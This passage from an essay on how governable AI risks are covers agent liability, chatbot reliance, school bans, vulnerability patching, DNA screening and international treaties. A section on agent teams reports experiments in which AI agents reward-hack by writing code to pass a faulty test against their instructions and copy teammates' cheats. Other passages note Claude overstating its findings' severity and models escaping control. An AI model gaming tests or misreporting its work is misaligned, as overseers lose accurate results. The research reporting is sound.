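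The bank could be responsible for the agent as it would be for an employee or a machine. But Reed and colleagues explain that liability in both cases usually depends on what the firm could have foreseen and what precautions it took. If nobody could have foreseen the calls, the customers may have no one to claim from. A stricter rule would compensate them, but it would also make the bank pay for faults it could not have found. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible while giving more weight to what developers and others in the chain contributed, knew and could have prevented.

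A deployer can limit the damage an agent does without predicting its behaviour. An office that gives an agent a prepaid card with $200 on it can lose at most $200 through that card. A bank could block all of its agent's outgoing calls after 8 p.m., whatever the agent decides to do. These limits make the agent less useful, so deployers will be tempted to relax them, and the law should hold them responsible for that choice.

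Requiring a person to approve each action may work less well. Reed and colleagues warn that people can stop using their own judgement and approve whatever the system suggests. An employee who approves 400 payments a day, for example, has little time to investigate each one.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated users among the most vulnerable to AI risks and among the least responsible for them. Somebody might object that users can always stop, since nobody has to confide in a chatbot and a person who feels too attached to one can delete the app.

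But the company, not the user, decides whether a character remembers personal details, plays a romantic partner, or sends a message when the user has been away. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits against Character.ai, a company whose chatbots take on personalities. The suits allege that its bots were "addictive-by-design" and encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. A lonely teenager may also be at risk for many other reasons. Still, it would be odd to rely mainly on the teenager's restraint, since emotional reliance weakens it.

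In the leverage model, users have full coverage of the harm to themselves but often low effectiveness, and they have almost no leverage over the harm to anyone else. The company can change the design for everyone at once. When OpenAI withdrew the excessively flattering version of GPT-4o, the change also reached people who enjoyed the flattery and would never have switched it off. Some users may move to a less careful company's app, so substitution isn't zero, but attachment to a particular character probably makes moving less attractive.

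Parents, friends and doctors have some leverage as well. They may notice that someone has stopped going out, which the company can't see.

### Warnings and training

Warnings are cheap, and companies like them because they leave the product unchanged. The evidence that they work is mixed. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic questions and estimation tasks. Participants answered alone, saw a language model's advice, and then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw its uncertain parts highlighted, and some saw advice that left out the final answer. These measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. Such warnings are useful where following a wrong answer is much worse than ignoring a right one, as with drug doses.

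Training has done poorly in a related field, defence against phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who received training fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who didn't. Most spent very little time on the training material.

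An organisation that relies on staff to spot fraud needs nearly all of them to succeed, because one mistake may let the attacker in. Better training might help staff spot more fraud, but the organisation would do better to make mistakes less harmful, for example by requiring a physical security key as well as a password. Phishing is also only one of the harms that AI can make worse.

### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

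Institutions can sometimes make choices that are hard for individual users to make alone. A pupil who gives up AI while classmates keep using it may get lower marks for the same effort. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts removed that choice, at least in school. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, September 2026).

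A district controls its own devices, networks and classrooms, but not pupils' phones at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the harm to learning comes from using AI at school, that a district ban stops 90% of this use, and that a third of the prevented harm returns because pupils use AI at home instead. The district's leverage through the ban is then 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 18% of the harm. It could gain more by changing the work it sets. If pupils write their essays by hand in class, the teacher doesn't need to know what software they have at home.

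It is also unclear how much harm there is to prevent. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review in which only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A complete ban stops both uses, but it is easier to enforce than a rule that allows explanations and forbids answers, and it may be sensible while the evidence is so limited. Later, a large district could use its buying power to demand a tutor that withholds answers, which a single pupil or parent could hardly do.

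### Defence without control of the model

A defender's leverage doesn't depend on which model an attacker uses. In the earlier example, a rival's open-weight release reduced a developer's leverage over browser break-ins from 16% to 3.2%. Suppose 60% of the harm comes through one company's browser, faster fixes would stop half of it, and a fifth of the stopped harm would return because attackers turned to other browsers. The browser maker's leverage is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24%. The new open-weight model doesn't change the attackers' choice of browsers, so it doesn't directly increase substitution. It may still reduce effectiveness, because a better model can write an attack before users receive the fix.

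Defenders can use AI too. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank didn't need to know whether the criminal had used AI, or whose AI it was, to stop the transfer.

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count was slightly lower, and it put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. A forecast reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) was far too low. VulnCheck attributes most of the new flaws to searches with AI.

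Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, and VulnCheck says that share has stayed steady. Because the number of flaws has doubled, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. Other counts suggest a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The lists differ in what they include, but all of them show attackers exploiting more flaws than before.

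Google attributes the growth mainly to flaws that already had a published fix. Attackers can use AI to study these fixes, as in the browser example. Finding and publishing more flaws can therefore leave people less safe if they are slow to install the fixes.

The best-documented case of AI finding flaws faster than people can fix them is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports what it finds to their maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings but had listed only 7,349. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security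 Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks these down:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Only 15 of the fixes had been added since early September. But the ledger probably makes repair look slower than it is. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings while its ledger showed 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). A later count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects. That is still only about 12%, compared with 4% of the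 reported flaws in the November ledger.

So finding flaws is no longer the main limit, at least for open-source software. Somebody has to check that each finding is real, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The new service lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which removes Anthropic's bottleneck partly by shifting the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. According to Poireault, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Claude also tends to overstate how serious its findings are. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings as serious.

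Companies that own their code and pay people to repair it have patched faster. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can't assign more engineers. Paying for their time would probably prevent more harm now than sending them another thousand bug reports.

A published fix also protects nobody until people install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch others. Yet 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). The patching data date from February 2026, so organisations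 may have become quicker, but they would need to patch more than ten times as fast to keep up. A hospital can't always patch that fast, because it may first have to test that an update won't stop its equipment working.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will normally wait 30 days before disclosing a serious flaw, rather than 90, to speed up repairs. Anthropic argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it secret protects people for less time. This is a good reason to hurry, but volunteer maintainers may not have time to meet the shorter deadline. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and promises to send a patch with its reports where it can. It also makes exceptions for flaws that nobody can fix that quickly, such as some in critical infrastructure.

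Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. If the median time to install a patch is still 87 days, more than half of the affected organisations will be unprotected when the details are published. The maintainer will have done its part by releasing the patch, and it will be up to whoever runs the computers to install it.

### Screening orders for DNA

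A virus designed on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which gives those companies a chance to stop an attacker regardless of which AI model the attacker used, if any. The company compares the order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous viruses and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If there is a match, an expert can ask what the DNA is for before the company ships it.

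AI can help attackers evade the comparison by designing a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested this entirely on a computer, using tens of thousands of redesigned proteins. Screening programs missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the programs' makers on improvements, and the improved programs caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. Only the DNA companies need to adopt an improvement to screening, whereas millions of people must install a browser fix.

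Many companies screen DNA orders voluntarily, but not all do it well. In *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. An attacker would still need considerable skill to turn the fragments into a working virus. But they would need only one supplier with weak checks, so a company that refuses the order may lose the sale without preventing the harm.

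## Risks that need many actors to act together

How much one actor can achieve depends on how its efforts combine with everyone else's. One DNA synthesis company with weak checks can undo the efforts of all the others. But a bank that improves its fraud checks protects its own customers even if other banks do nothing.

### Three ways that efforts combine

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the total amount was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983) described two other possibilities in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the best-shot rule only the largest contribution counts, and under the weakest-link rule only the smallest does.

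Finding a safety technique follows the best-shot rule. If one laboratory discovers a reliable way to stop models from lying about their work and publishes it, it doesn't matter that the others failed. Reducing fraud is closer to a sum of everyone's efforts, since each bank or phone company that does more prevents some additional fraud. Preventing the release of a dangerous open-weight model follows the weakest-link rule, because a single developer can make such a model available to everyone by publishing it.

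Suppose each developer able to build this model has a 0.9 probability of keeping it private, independently of the others. The probability that all of them do so is 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.59 with five developers and 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.35 with ten. Each of the ten would need a probability of about 0.99 to raise the joint probability to 0.9. Extra developers help in a best-shot problem, where one success is enough. If ten developers each have an independent 0.1 chance of finding the safety technique, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

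When controlling a risk requires every developer to comply, the average probability of compliance can be misleading. If nine developers each comply independently with probability 0.99 and the tenth with probability 0.3, the average is 0.92, but the chance that all ten comply is only 0.27. Most of the possible improvement would come from persuading the tenth.

Developers face many of the same laws, customers and research findings, so their decisions aren't independent. They may tend to comply or fail together, which makes it more likely that all of them comply. If ten developers always made the same choice, that probability would be 0.9, instead of 0.35 if they decided independently. But competition can have the opposite effect. When nine developers hold back, the tenth has more to gain from publishing, because it would have the market to itself. In the worst case, no two developers ever fail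 together, so their ten 0.1 chances of failure add up to 1 and one of them is certain to publish. A law that binds every developer moves them towards the better case, where they all make the same choice.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short of what is needed by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, anyone who neglects their part loses the shared benefit too, whereas under the best-shot rule everyone can wait for someone else to make the effort. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported this finding.

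This is only mildly encouraging for AI. It assumes that everyone would rather have the public good than save the effort, but a developer may gain customers by publishing a dangerous model while strangers suffer most of the harm.

### The race between developers and states

Suppose two rival developers can each launch a new model now or test it for three more months. The table shows invented profits for one developer, in billions of dollars.

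| | Rival tests | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 10 | 5 |
| Developer launches now | 14 | 8 |

Launching now is more profitable whatever the rival does, so both launch and earn $8 billion each, though each would have earned $10 billion if both had tested. A $5 billion fine for skipping the tests would reduce the bottom row to 9 and 3, and testing would then be more profitable in both cases.

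A government can impose this fine on the developers it regulates, but nobody can fine the United States or China for racing each other. Before holding back, each would need some assurance that the other was doing the same.

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. These are averages of opinions, but they suggest the panel thought people could slow or soften the race.

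In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers loss of control the default outcome if companies soon build AI far more capable than people. Their ratings of the danger remaining under each response reflect that view.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
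|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt dangerous AI work, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher favour the halt but admit that it is hard to implement and isn't a complete strategy. They also argue that countries should build the means to halt, which they call an "Off Switch", even if they haven't decided to use it. This seems a sensible place to start, since even a government that doubts the danger can see the value of being able to stop.

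Threats of sabotage require less cooperation, but they depend on AI projects being secure enough to keep out terrorists yet open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them.

### Concentration of power

The expert panel was less optimistic about concentrated power. Even with pragmatic mitigations, it put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%.

The companies and governments best placed to limit concentrated power often benefit from it, which is one reason for pessimism. National competition law can restrain a company, but it does little about a government that controls the leading models. An international body with the power to halt AI work would also hold great power, which may be why Barnett and Scher rate every danger except lock-in as low under a halt.

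Until now, ordinary people have had some leverage because rulers have needed their help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. If AI systems replace most soldiers, police officers and officials, a ruler needs far fewer people to cooperate.

Laws could reserve certain jobs for humans, but the number of humans also matters. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement might prevent some accidents, but one obedient officer could satisfy it, so it wouldn't replace the protection that comes from needing thousands of people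 to obey.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because no economy or government has ever been able to function without human workers.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI does most of the work, wages will shrink, and businesses will have less reason to make what people want. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies will also depend less on its citizens, as governments that rely on oil revenue do today. And if AI runs the police and the army, protests will threaten those in charge less.

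Fixing one part of this problem can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living while it depended much less on them.

Hardly anyone can prevent this alone. A firm that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, so substitution is close to 1. Developers can't solve the problem by making each model follow instructions, since the instructions may be to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, but they suggest limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's control over institutions, and measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP. A national statistics office could start measuring it without waiting for other countries.

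*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they assume AI will keep progressing while people lose influence. This assumption may be wrong, because millions of people who had lost their jobs could elect a government that slowed AI down. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make such a vote harder to win. If they are right, voters have more influence now than they will later.

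### AI agents that copy one another

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether these agents learn to cheat from their teammates. Vaid preregistered the designs and predictions of all 17 experiments, which used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

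Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' programs. The record usually labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

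When agents running gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of these agents might have cheated anyway, but the experiments that changed only what the record showed are good evidence that seeing others cheat makes agents more likely to cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

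Whoever runs a team of agents can do a lot to reduce cheating. Much of the early cheating was caused by one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings from honest agents also helped, reducing cheating in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds. But the warnings had to come early, because once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

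Developers can also influence this risk. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

It is also unclear how strongly bad behaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where agents seem to have picked up unwanted behaviour from a message board. But they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat.

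Risks are harder to govern when the agents belong to different organisations. If a bank's agent negotiates with agents from its suppliers and customers, nobody writes all the instructions or sees all the messages. The trading algorithms in the 2010 flash crash were in this position, which is why Critch and Russell blamed diffused responsibility. After the crash, American regulators had stock exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moved too sharply. No single trader could have prevented the crash, but the exchanges could interrupt the next one because all the trades passed through them. A payment network might similarly pause transactions by AI agents that start making strange payments.

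### Whether some risks have no governor

There is a good case that nobody has leverage over some risks. A developer that drops out of the race or a firm that refuses to automate achieves very little, because its rivals take its customers. Telling developers and firms that they share responsibility changes little if each can truthfully answer that its own restraint would be pointless.

The opposing view is that the leverage exists, but someone has to combine it through a treaty, a law or an industry agreement. The $5 billion fine, for example, gives neither developer any new ability, but makes each one's restraint worthwhile by changing what the other will do. On this view, "no actor" describes a missing institution rather than a permanent feature of the risk.

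These views are compatible, because the first is about how much a single actor can do and the second is about whether a risk can be governed at all. The disagreement is over which combinations of actors are realistic. Some risks, such as the race between states, clearly can't be governed by any single actor. It is much harder to show that no combination of actors could govern a risk, since a country that refuses to sign a treaty this year may sign one after an accident. The gradual loss of human influence is the strongest candidate for such a risk, because nobody has yet worked out what the parties should agree to do.

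### Two treaties

CFCs, chemicals once common in fridges and aerosol cans, damage the ozone layer wherever people release them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production, and they later agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

Several things made it easier for countries to phase out CFCs together under the Montreal Protocol. Fairly few companies produced CFCs, and some of them could profit from selling substitutes. A fund helped developing countries with the cost. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out less attractive. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern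 China. Emissions then fell again.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from making biological weapons but gives nobody the job of checking that they comply. It may well have discouraged other governments, but the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme of any member, joined and secretly expanded it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

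Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips and models, as was the case with CFCs. But AI developers have no harmless substitute to sell, and dangerous models can't be detected by sampling the air, as CFCs can.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes that its members will sign the compact that November, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

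- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not explain how to check whether a country is keeping its promises. Some promises would be fairly easy to check. Other countries would soon notice if a government refused to let independent experts in. Inspectors could compare a developer's incident reports with its internal records, and use power consumption and cloud companies' records to look for large undeclared training runs. Meters inside the chips would provide better evidence, but Ansari doesn't expect them to be widely available before 2032.

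Inspections can work even if they miss most training runs. Suppose a secret project needs five large training runs, and inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing each one. The chance of missing all five is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.17, so they would catch the project 83% of the time. The true figure would be lower if a state could hide a whole data centre, because inspectors who missed one run there would probably miss the rest.

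Human control is the hardest to verify. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). So even an inspector with full access to a model could not certify that people will stay in control of it. For now, inspectors under the compact could verify that a developer ran certain tests and reported the results, which is a weaker promise than Burnham wants. The institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

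The compact would also need the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and made winning the race against China a priority. Even so, the two countries made narrower agreements in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026) and to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither agreement requires anyone to slow down, which is probably why they were possible. But an incident channel would at least give each side practice in telling the other about its failures, and inspections would require much more of this disclosure.

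If some countries refused to join, the members could restrict sales of advanced chips to them, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside it. This might persuade a country that has to import its chips. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, and its effect on China would weaken as Chinese companies learned to make their own.

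## Where severity and governability part

A risk's governability depends on the best result that a realistic combination of actors could achieve with acceptable tradeoffs, which makes it different from the leverage of any one actor.

With the invented numbers for browser break-ins, a law covering every hosted model would prevent 51% of the harm, and faster fixes from the browser maker would prevent 24%. If the two measures work independently, 37% of the harm remains (0.49 × 0.76), so together they prevent 63%. The risk's governability is then 63%, unless someone can find a better combination. Closing every AI company might prevent more, but few people would accept the consequences.

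If no legislature will pass the law, the best combination might be one careful developer (16%) and the browser maker, who together would prevent 1 − 0.84 × 0.76 = 36%. So two people who agree about every actor's leverage can still disagree about governability if they differ on which laws could pass or what those laws should cost. The time allowed matters too, since a treaty that is unrealistic by 2028 may be realistic by 2035.

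### A comparison with car safety

Car engineers already rate danger and control separately. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems, they give each hazard three ratings:

- severity (S0 to S3), which is how badly people would be hurt
- exposure (E0 to E4), which is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous
- controllability (C0 to C3), which is how easily the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm

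A hazard is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could normally avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could. Suppose a faulty steering motor suddenly turns the wheels at motorway speed. The crash could kill (S3), cars often travel that fast (E4), and few drivers could react in time (C3). The hazard gets the strictest overall rating, D, and the manufacturer must take the most care to prevent it. If the engineers fit a weaker motor that almost any driver can overpower, the hazard becomes C1 and the overall rating falls two steps to B, even though a crash would be just as deadly.

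AI risks need the same separation, but governability differs from controllability. Controllability concerns a driver who has a few seconds to react, whereas governability also covers what organisations could do years before any harm occurs. An attacker who is stopped from using one model may look for another, while a mechanical fault, such as a faulty steering motor, doesn't adapt in this way. A fault is fairly safe if 99% of drivers can handle it, but a dangerous model may still become public even if 99% of developers would keep it private.

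The most important difference is who is responsible for a hazard when control is poor. Under the car standard, every car has a manufacturer, which must deal with the hazards that drivers can't control. When two states race each other to build more powerful AI, no one has that responsibility.

### The expert panel's estimates

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated the severity of each risk in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures specifically for AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For each scenario, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. These are the average probabilities they gave to catastrophe:

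| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | 58% |

Misalignment fell by 8 points, or a little under half, to 9%. The intervals overlap a good deal, so the order of the risks is uncertain. The categories also overlap, so adding the probabilities for "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" would count some catastrophes twice. The first covers deliberate use of AI to cause harm, while the second covers skills such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident.

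"Catastrophic" covers ten kinds of harm, including more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, the collapse of infrastructure across several countries, a total surveillance state, and authoritarian rule that nobody can end. These harms are far from equal. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, then $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million-death threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The concentration of power could therefore be more severe than readers would infer from its 18%.

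The financial threshold also makes some familiar risks look catastrophic. One expert thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI under $20 billion a year, even with pragmatic mitigations. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which is enough to count as catastrophic. This may help explain why the panel gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. Another reason may be that specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

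### Why the falls don't measure governability

The probability of competitive dynamics fell by the largest proportion in the table, although people often call this risk ungovernable. Rounding can't explain this, because even if the 7% was really 7.5%, the fall would be 55%, much larger than the others.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their design cannot separate three explanations for the larger falls, so these falls don't establish that the race is the easiest of these risks to govern. The experts may have thought these risks more tractable, mitigations may already have been under way, or the risks may have had further to fall, since a risk that starts at 20% can drop by 10 points and one that starts at 8% can't. Comparing proportional falls partly addresses the third explanation, but not the second.

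Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures were feasible. They also deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have imagined better testing and another an international treaty.

Competitive dynamics pose a further difficulty because the scenario assumes that companies and governments make sensible efforts, and a race gives them strong reasons not to. Much of the 58% may reflect the fairly obvious point that racing would be safer if the racers agreed to be careful. Governability depends on whether they could realistically reach that agreement. The estimate is still mildly encouraging because it suggests the experts thought an agreement would help.

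Concentration of power fell least of the four, although the scenario makes the same generous assumption. One expert, quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Safer models wouldn't change that, so MIT suggests adding competition policy and labour protections.

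A risk can have a high probability after mitigation without being hard to govern. The probability of environmental harm remained at 12%, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks, even though cloud companies directly control where they build and what power they buy.

### Eight risks compared

The next table combines severity with the evidence on what each kind of actor can do. "High" governability means that a realistic combination of actors could probably remove more than half of the expected harm within five years. "Medium" means between a fifth and a half, and "low" means less than a fifth. The governability and confidence ratings are the author's judgements.

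| Risk | Severity | Actors with most leverage | What limits them | Governability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using hosted models | High | Developers, and states that can bind them all | Attackers can get past safeguards or switch to open-weight models | Medium | Moderate |
| Cyberattacks using open-weight models | High | Software makers, organisations that install fixes, and developers before release | Nobody can recall the weights, and fixes arrive slowly | Low to medium | Moderate |
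| A pandemic engineered with AI | High | DNA suppliers, states and developers | One careless supplier may be enough | Medium to high | Low |
| Misaligned models escaping control | High, but very uncertain | Developers | Tests are unreliable and rivals may not be careful | Medium | Very low |
| A race between developers and states | High | The American and Chinese governments | Neither wants to slow down alone | Low | Low |
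| Concentration of power | High, and possibly permanent | Legislatures, courts and competition authorities | Those who could act may benefit from not acting | Low | Moderate |
| Cloned-voice fraud | Moderate | Banks, phone companies and voice-model companies | Fraudsters change their methods | High | Moderate |
| Biased loan decisions | Moderate | Banks and the developers that supply them | People disagree about what is fair | High | Fairly high |

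The panel's single figure of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers both kinds of cyberattack and the pandemic, which is one reason the table rates severity in words rather than numbers. "Moderate" is relative, since fraud and discrimination do a great deal of harm in total.

### Severe and hard to govern

The race, the concentration of power and attacks with open-weight models are all severe and hard to govern. There is some reason to expect severe risks to be hard to govern, since a harm usually becomes enormous by spreading beyond any organisation that could have stopped it. By contrast, a bank can stop a biased loan model from harming new applicants by switching it off, and the model was never likely to harm people who didn't apply to that bank.

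But part of the pattern comes from how people measure severity. Flying looks safe because people inspect aircraft and train pilots, and without that it would be among the most dangerous ways to travel. The panel's business-as-usual scenario likewise includes what companies and governments already do, so a risk they have largely controlled gets a lower figure. The risks at the top of the list will tend to be those that existing measures don't address, and some of those may be neglected rather than ungovernable.

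### Severe but more governable

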